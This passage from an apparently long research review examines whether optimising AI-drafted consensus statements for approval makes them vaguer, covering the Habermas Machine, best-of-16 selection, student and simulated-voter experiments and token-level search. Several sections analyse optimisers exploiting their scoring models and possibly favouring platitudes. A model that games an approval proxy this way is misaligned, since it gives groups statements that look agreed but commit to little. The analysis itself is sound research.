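Across all the match-ups, people chose the vague candidate about half the time. In a more careful comparison, the same person saw two precise candidates and, separately, the same pair with one made vague. Being vague raised a candidate's support by 0.8 percentage points (95% interval −2 to 4) when the candidates had no party labels and by 2.1 points (0 to 4) when they did. It also removed 1.58 bits of commitment, so the gain per bit was about 0.5 points without labels and 1.3 with them. If consensus statements behaved the same way, making them vaguer would gain them almost no approval per bit.

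The averages combine two kinds of match-up with very different results. In the first, the precise candidate stood at the midpoint of the vague candidate's range, as in the example of the medium cut. Without party labels, only 32% of people chose the vague candidate. In the second, the precise candidate and the midpoint of the vague candidate's range were equally far from the voter, on opposite sides. The vague candidate's range also included a position closer to the voter, and 64% chose that candidate.

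The first match-up is closer to editing a consensus statement, because people choose between a position and a more specific version of it. About two-thirds preferred the specific version. Tomz and Van Houweling left these unlabelled pairs out of the same-person comparison, because making both candidates precise would have made them identical. The 0.8-point gain therefore excludes the comparison that matters most for consensus statements. Tomz and Van Houweling suspect that the 32% who chose the vaguer version is unusually low, since voters who see two candidates differing only in vagueness may take the description as a hint that vagueness is bad. Members comparing two drafts of a statement might well react the same way.

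Few people seem to have chosen the vague candidate because they hoped for a better outcome. When the precise candidate held exactly the voter's position, the vague one could not have been closer, yet 25% still chose the vague one in the unlabelled version. When the precise candidate was at the midpoint but away from the voter's position, so that the vague one might turn out closer, the share rose to 34%. Hope or a taste for risk can explain only the extra nine points. The remaining 25% may include some mistakes and people who value flexibility.

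People who said they prefer to avoid risks were 9 points less likely to choose the vague candidate when there were no party labels. People who were extremely sure of their own position were also 9 points less likely, though that estimate could be due to chance. A group whose members hold firm views may therefore be less receptive to a vague statement than one whose members are undecided.

When candidates had party labels, vagueness gained 5.3 points among voters of the same party and nothing among voters of the other party. The gain was a net of only six people out of 114. Voters placed vague candidates from their own party 0.32 steps closer to themselves than the middle of the range, and those from the other party 0.11 steps further away, though the second difference was not significant. As in the Habermas Machine data, vagueness did little to convert opponents, but here it helped with supporters.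 Voters may trust their own party to interpret a vague promise well, but a statement written by a machine for a divided group comes with no such trust.

Later studies found less benefit from vagueness. In *Medicare for All, Some, or None*, Simas ran an experiment on Kamala Harris's unclear position on healthcare before the 2020 presidential election. Ambiguity gave Harris little or no advantage over two leading Democratic rivals, and among some participants it hurt her against Elizabeth Warren. It also lowered her favourability relative to Donald Trump. Voters already knew these candidates, so they may have seen a vague position as evasion. The earlier experiment used neutral descriptions to avoid that impression.

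Krupnikov and Ryan (2017), in *Choice vs. Action*, question whether people who pick an ambiguous candidate in a survey are willing to act on that preference. Their experiment distinguishes between stating a preference and paying to vote. The same distinction matters for a consensus statement that members will have to carry out, and the fall in strong agreement that Dong and colleagues found is a reason to take it seriously. *Ambiguous Platforms and Correlated Preferences*, a later laboratory study, describes the reasons for ambiguity's appeal as unclear and proposes a new explanation based on how voters' preferences are related.

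### Why the findings differ

The vague candidates in the experiments were weak, while the DELTA tests detect ambiguity, so the two sets of results can't directly contradict each other. The Antarctic cases add a third property, since a proposal can demand less of its opponents without being weak or ambiguous.

Prothro and Grigg found very high agreement with ambiguous texts, while Dong and colleagues found that ambiguity made no clear difference. These results seem to conflict, because both studies used texts whose consequences people disagree about. But Prothro and Grigg compared a principle with its own consequences, whereas Dong and colleagues compared proposals that took different positions. The ambiguous proposal "The state should rethink who gets to drive" might be unpopular with taxi drivers and Uber drivers alike. Differences in popularity between positions can easily hide a benefit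 that ambiguity would bring to any one of them.

The principles were also unusual because people learn to endorse ideas like majority rule long before an interviewer asks about them. Agreement held across education, income, age and party, and Prothro and Grigg conclude that it has a cultural basis. Few people grow up endorsing a particular form of words on childcare or asylum, but a model drafting a consensus statement could still borrow familiar phrases such as "fairness" or "equal opportunity", which might win more approval than ordinary vague wording.

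The two studies also measured agreement differently. Prothro and Grigg recorded only whether people agreed, so their figures of 95% and above could include many people who agreed only mildly. The clearest effect in the Habermas Machine data was a move from strong to mild agreement, which a yes-or-no question can't detect.

None of these studies tested a policy statement that clearly permits almost everything. The vague candidates' statements covered three of the seven positions on the scale. Real candidates rarely go further. Tomz and Van Houweling found that only about 1% of the statements on tax levels in the 2007–2008 presidential debates left the whole scale open. But a reward model can select a statement that does, and people's reactions to a range of three positions don't show how they would react to all seven.

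An experiment could separate these effects by writing three versions of one position and showing each rater one of them at random:

- **Specific:** "The minimum wage should be $14 or $15."
- **Weak:** "The minimum wage should be somewhere between $10 and $20."
- **Ambiguous:** "The minimum wage should be fair to workers and affordable for small firms."

Detecting an eight-point difference in approval would take about 470 raters per version, the same as for the small-firm clause. Before seeing a version, each rater would mark which of the eleven whole-dollar wages from $10 to $20 are acceptable. A rater who marks five of them and still approves of the weak version is a hopeful reader. A rater who marks five and rejects it could be either cautious or averaging. A follow-up question about a narrower range, in which the rater accepts more than half of the wages but not all, would distinguish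 the two.

Raters who saw the ambiguous version would then mark which wages they think it permits. If both camps approve but mark wages that don't overlap, they haven't agreed on a wage. If they mark the same wages, the statement was clearer than it looked, and the drafter could name those wages and test whether approval holds.

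## What happened when people and systems optimised for approval

Several experiments have optimised statements for approval. Most measured real or predicted approval, but of the studies here only *Agora* also scored specificity. For the others, readers have to infer the effect on commitment from who disagreed, how strongly people agreed, and what the published examples rule out.

### Choosing the best of 16 drafts

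Bakker and colleagues compared four versions of their 2022 system, all built on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The first used only a prompt, and the second used a prompt with three worked examples. They fine-tuned the third on statements that earlier participants had rated highly for quality. The fourth used the same fine-tuned model to write 16 drafts and kept the one with the highest average predicted agreement. In the main comparison, 530 people in groups of five rated two statements from each version. Another 267 people, in groups of four, did the same on topics absent from the training data.

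Selecting from 16 drafts raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 13% on familiar topics and 30% on new ones, compared with a single draft from the same model. Fine-tuning had a larger effect, raising the odds by about 49% on familiar topics and 42% on new ones, compared with using worked examples. Much of the system's popularity therefore came from a training step based on quality rather than agreement.

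In rounds where the group started out divided, the version with selection won unanimous support 40.8% of the time. The fine-tuned model without selection did so 31.9% of the time, and the two prompted versions 31.6% and 33.8%, each with a margin of error of about five points. Fine-tuning made people like the statements more but didn't win over the last dissenters. Selection seems to have won over some of them, which it could have done by choosing either a better compromise or a vaguer statement.

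Quality ratings also rose with selection, but they don't show whether the statements stayed specific. Participants were told that a high-quality statement is clear and coherent and justifies its position. A vague statement such as "Wages should be fair, because everyone deserves a decent life" could meet all three criteria.

Their exclusion test is better evidence. Excluded members agreed with the statements 0.47 points less than included members did, but rated the statements' quality only 0.10 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. If the model had been writing statements that suit any group, excluded members would have agreed as much as everyone else. The result doesn't rule out statements that mention each included member's concern but recommend nothing.

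The system's advantage was largest at the top of the agreement scale, which also counts against ambiguity as the main explanation. In Dong and colleagues' reanalysis of Habermas Machine statements, more ambiguous statements received strong agreement less often. A system that won approval through ambiguity would therefore probably have shown the opposite pattern. This argument doesn't apply to weak statements, because nobody has tested how weakness affects strong agreement.

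Some of the published example statements clearly take a side. In one group of four, three members opposed a ban on smoking in the home. The selected statement said that the home is private and that smoking there should remain legal. Members rated it 5.5 out of 7 on average, though the one supporter of a ban somewhat disagreed with it. The unselected draft proposed a ban in homes with children and averaged 4.0. Both drafts give a clear answer, so in this case selection raised approval by favouring the majority's position, without making the statement obviously less definite. But two of the three opponents had also written about protecting children, and the selected statement left that out.

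Bakker and colleagues drew a second example at random from the divided rounds. The question was whether the government should subsidise house prices. The selected statement supported subsidies, but only for people who have a job and don't claim benefits, and it was almost a word-for-word copy of one member's opinion. A system can apparently find a popular statement by picking the opinion that the other members can best accept, and the statement is then as specific as that opinion.

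Two examples can't show how often this happens. The comparison also didn't control for the number of attempts, since the selecting version had 16 and the other had one.

### The Habermas Machine and human mediators

In the 2024 experiments by Tessler and colleagues, group members preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% to 44%, and endorsed them more strongly. Outside raters also judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative, which suggests that group members did not prefer them simply because they contained less than the mediators' statements.

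Informative statements can still leave most of the question unsettled. An outsider can learn a lot about the group from a paragraph on why some members want a higher minimum wage and others fear job losses, but the paragraph doesn't rule out any wage. The machine's statements were also about 20% longer, which left more room for information. A comparison of informativeness therefore needs the same correction for length as the comparison of endorsement.

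The experiment can show that the machine did better than these mediators, but not how optimisation changed the machine's own drafts. The mediators differ from the machine in too many ways to serve as a control. They may also have written vague statements, so the machine could be more specific than they were and still less specific than it would have been without selection.

Some evidence suggests that the machine's statements drew on more than the majority's opinions. Chooi and colleagues describe an analysis in which Tessler and colleagues converted opinions and winning statements into numerical representations, then predicted each winning statement as a weighted mixture of its group's opinions. Minority members' opinions had a noticeable weight in the mixture. The analysis measures whose views influenced a statement, but a statement can reflect everyone's views without committing anyone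 to a position.

Blair and Larson reproduce three of the machine's statements alongside the opinions behind them. Two are close copies of one member's opinion, as in the house-price example. On whether it is acceptable to use animals for food, the statement repeats a member's 112-word argument almost exactly. It calls for more meat alternatives and better animal welfare but sets no standard for farms to meet. On whether Britain's ties to Europe should be stronger, the statement supports stronger ties and recommends good relations without naming a policy. These statements take positions and give many reasons for them, but they rule out few actions.

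The public data would support a much better test, since they include the drafts that groups saw and the members' ratings and rankings. The most useful comparison would be between the full machine and the version without a simulated election, because both use the same drafting model. New readers could score both versions' statements for commitment, and the difference would show how much selection raises or lowers it. Comparing each group's first winning statement with the version revised after critiques would also show whether members' objections add or remove conditions.

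About 200 pairs of statements would be enough to detect a change of 0.05 on a commitment scale from 0 to 1. This assumes that each statement's score has a standard deviation of 0.19 and that the two scores in a pair are unrelated. Paying 30 people to read each of the 400 statements would cost about $36,000 at the rate Dong and colleagues paid. Bakker and colleagues spent about £46,000 on their study.

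### Students maximising predicted support

Ravi and colleagues had 44 students optimise policies for predicted support. The students wrote policies on the minimum wage and on prioritising domestic workers in hiring, and could recalculate the predicted support after each revision. The predictions were for 90 Americans who had given voice interviews on the two topics. A leaderboard and a $50 bonus rewarded the most popular policies. The design is useful partly because the students could explain their tactics afterwards, and 12 did so in interviews.

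Predicted support rose from about 50% to 70–75%, whether students saw only the spread of support or could also hear the interviewees' reasons. The two groups differed mainly in their composite quality scores.

One part of that score is specificity, which the rubric rates from 0 to 3:

| Score | Requirement | Example from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No policy content | "Hiring should be fair to everyone" |
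| 1 | A direction only | "Minimum wage should be raised" |
| 2 | At least one concrete parameter | "Raise the minimum wage to $15" |
| 3 | Several parameters, often linked | $18, funded by a tax on the top 1%, with stipends for small businesses |

The other parts are justification (J, from 0 to 2), acknowledgement of other perspectives (P, 0 or 1) and validity (V, 0 or 1), which gives irrelevant entries a score of zero. With S for specificity, the composite is

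Q = V × (S/9 + J/6 + P/3)

Claude Opus 4.6 applied the rubric. Its specificity scores agreed closely with those of two human coders on 12 trial statements (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Specificity accounts for little of the 0.11-point gap between the groups. Under the formula, the small difference in specificity contributes about 0.01, while the difference in perspective acknowledgement (0.59 against 0.31) contributes about 0.09. A study of this size could easily miss a moderate effect on specificity.

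The topic made a much larger difference. Among students who heard reasons, specificity averaged about 2.0 on the minimum wage and 1.3 on hiring, and the other group showed nearly the same gap. Students may have been more familiar with the minimum wage, but they may also have been tired by the time they reached hiring, since everyone did the minimum wage first.

The rubric's specificity score also doesn't measure how much a statement commits to. "Raise the minimum wage to $15" and "set the minimum wage at $1 or more" would both score 2 because each contains a concrete parameter, even though the second rules out almost nothing.

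Since the two groups ended with similar support and similar specificity, hearing reasons doesn't seem to have moved students beyond the curve. The published averages don't show whether either group moved along it while revising, because Ravi and colleagues averaged each student's specificity over all of that student's drafts. A student who started at 3 and ended at 1 has the same average as one who stayed at 2.

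Ravi and colleagues plot the composite score draft by draft, but it can rise while specificity falls. Suppose a student replaces "raise the minimum wage to $15" with "raise the minimum wage, while recognising that small firms may struggle". Specificity drops from 2 to 1, which lowers the composite by 0.11, but acknowledging another perspective raises it by 0.33. They saved every draft with its author and time, so they could plot specificity the same way with little extra work.

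The interviews suggest that some students did trade away meaning. One who saw only the totals described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". Others in that group lowered a figure or softened the language. A student who heard reasons concluded instead that saying less works better. Adding words and cutting them can both make a policy less specific, which is another reason not to measure commitment by word count.

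Others gained support by adding detail. One proposed raising the general minimum wage and setting a still higher one for first responders. Another proposed hiring overseas workers only when they are demonstrably more skilled, and otherwise training domestic workers. These policies resemble the small-firm clause in the invented ladder, which raised both endorsement and commitment.

Whether such a clause raised predicted support depended on GPT-4.1, which made the predictions. One student added a subsidy for small businesses and said the model "acted like it never existed". If the model overlooks concessions, students lose their main reason to write them and have relatively more reason to be vague. Ravi and colleagues found that the predictions matched the interviewees' own earlier answers 82% of the time, but they checked only the two original proposals, one of which was a $30 minimum wage.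 Nobody asked the interviewees about the students' revised policies. Some of the 20-to-25-point rise may therefore come from students finding wording for which the model overestimates support.

### Writing with and without the opinions

Chooi and colleagues used simulated voters on six topics to compare statements written with and without access to the voters' opinions. In each trial, GPT-5-mini played 100 people with detailed invented biographies, wrote a statement for each, and ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. The researchers then prompted a GPT model to write common-ground statements, varying how much information it received about a sample of 20 voters.

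They scored the results with their veto test, in which a group can block a statement if its members all prefer enough of the alternatives to it. The score, called critical epsilon, is the amount by which the strongest such group exceeds the threshold for blocking. If 80% of voters all prefer the same 48% of alternatives, the score is 0.80 + 0.48 − 1 = 0.28. Lower is better, and zero means no group can block the statement. The averages below come from their results for each topic.

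| What the writer saw | Mixed voters, six topics | Conservative voters, six topics | Conservative voters, abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 0.010 | 0.073 | 0.278 |
| 20 voters' statements | 0.013 | 0.061 | 0.231 |
| Statements and rankings | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.198 |
| Descriptions of 20 voters | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.107 |
| No new text (one voter's statement at random) | 0.018 | 0.075 | 0.175 |

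With mixed voters, the writer that saw only the topic did slightly better than the one that read 20 statements. This is weak evidence for generic writing, because the test hardly separates good statements from average ones here. With abortion excluded, the topic-only statements average 0.010, the same as statements picked at random from the voters.

Descriptions of the voters improved the statements a lot when the voters were conservative. On abortion, the statement generated from the topic alone did worse than a random conservative's own statement, so it was evidently written for a different public. Adding descriptions of the voters cut the score by more than half (lower is better).

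This pattern may have arisen because the topic-only statement on abortion took a position that conservatives reject, or because it had little content. A bland statement can pass the veto test in a divided population and fail it in a like-minded one. Suppose two equal camps each rank a platitude below their own camp's 50 statements and above the other camp's 50. Each camp is half the voters and prefers half the alternatives, so its score is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 and it can't block the platitude. If all the voters belong to one camp and prefer 60 of the 100 statements to the platitude, the score is 1 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.60.

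A ranking test therefore favours platitudes more in divided groups than in like-minded ones. In a like-minded group, a platitude has to compete with specific statements that most people like. In a divided group, each side ranks the other's specific statements near the bottom, and a platitude only has to beat those. Chooi and colleagues didn't score the statements for specificity, so their results can't show which explanation is right. Scoring just the abortion statements would help, because a statement that rules out many abortion laws is unlikely to be a platitude.

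### Building a statement word by word

Blair and Larson's search methods optimise hardest for approval because they do so at every token. They recognise that when no next word suits everybody, a search that looks only one token ahead may pick an uninformative word that avoids commitment. They therefore look several tokens ahead, so that the search can accept a contentious opening if a suitable qualification follows. They didn't test whether this preserves content, and they report no measure of specificity for any method.

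Egalitarian perplexity measures a statement's predicted fit for the least satisfied member of a group, and lower scores mean a better fit. On three questions from the Habermas Machine data, beam search, which keeps the four most promising partial statements at each step, had an average score of 2.87. Looking ahead four tokens scored 4.18, and picking the best of four complete drafts scored 6.35. The original Habermas Machine statements scored 15.69.

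The example on democracy shows that this score can differ greatly from approval. Five members were asked whether we are living in a golden age of democracy. Two said yes, two said no, and the fifth thought most Western countries were doing comparatively well. Beam search produced a statement that begins "We are not living in a golden age of democracy", which contradicts two members. Yet this method had the best score, supposedly because its statements suited even the least satisfied member. Most of the words in such a sentence are predictable whichever side a person is on, so one unwelcome "not" has little effect on the average.

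In this case, the method with the best score took a clear side, while the lookahead search wrote a much longer paragraph concluding that the state of democracy is "complex and multifaceted". The pattern reversed on eating meat, where beam search wrote 36 words asking for animals to be treated with "respect and care", while the best of four drafts also called for moderation, humane slaughter and sustainable farming. The simulated members' prompt asked for a statement of under 50 tokens, which may have encouraged brevity.

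A second set of experiments suggests that the methods partly exploit the model used to score the statements. Blair and Larson generated statements for five questions with Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and scored them with both Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B. When they increased the number of complete drafts from one to 50 and kept the best, perplexity fell by 60% under Gemma, from 18.59 to 7.43, but by only 36% under Llama, from 11.92 to 7.58. Beam search did better than the best of five drafts when scored by Gemma (7.84 against 9.75) but worse when scored by Llama (10.16 against 7.67).

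GPT-4.1 also ranked the statements from six methods from each member's point of view. Choosing the best of 50 drafts had the best worst-case rank, and lookahead search had the worst, although Gemma had ranked it third. None of the three judges was human. In an earlier check with 42 people who had written about abortion, Blair and Larson found only a fairly low correlation between this kind of likelihood score and people's agreement ratings.

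### Larger groups

The Habermas Machine's developers expected blandness to become a problem in large groups, but most of the evidence from human participants comes from groups of four or five. Blair and Larson ran one test with 41 simulated residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county, using opinions about how to improve the area.

| Method | Egalitarian perplexity | What the statement proposes |
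|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 3.29 | Affordable housing, public transport, mental-health resources, better roads, inclusiveness |
| Best of four drafts | 6.17 | Faster internet, traffic safety, public transport, education, public health, economic equality |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 14.08 | Traffic cameras, arts education, renters' rights, support for refugees, enforcement of parking rules |

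The worst-scoring statement is the only one that names measures as concrete as traffic cameras and parking enforcement. The other two list goals that few residents would oppose, without specifying which should come first or who should pay. The developers feared this result, but it comes from a single run with one statement per method.

The perplexity score may also create a trade-off between endorsement and specificity that real residents don't have. Specific words are harder to predict than general ones, so a model simulating a resident who never mentioned traffic cameras will assign "traffic cameras" a lower probability than "better roads". That raises the perplexity even if the resident would be glad to have the cameras.

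Residents in the real consultation voted on one another's comments on Pol.is, so a researcher could compare support for comments that propose the same concrete measures with support for comments about general goals. If the concrete comments are about as popular, the large gap in perplexity reflects how predictable the words are more than what people want.
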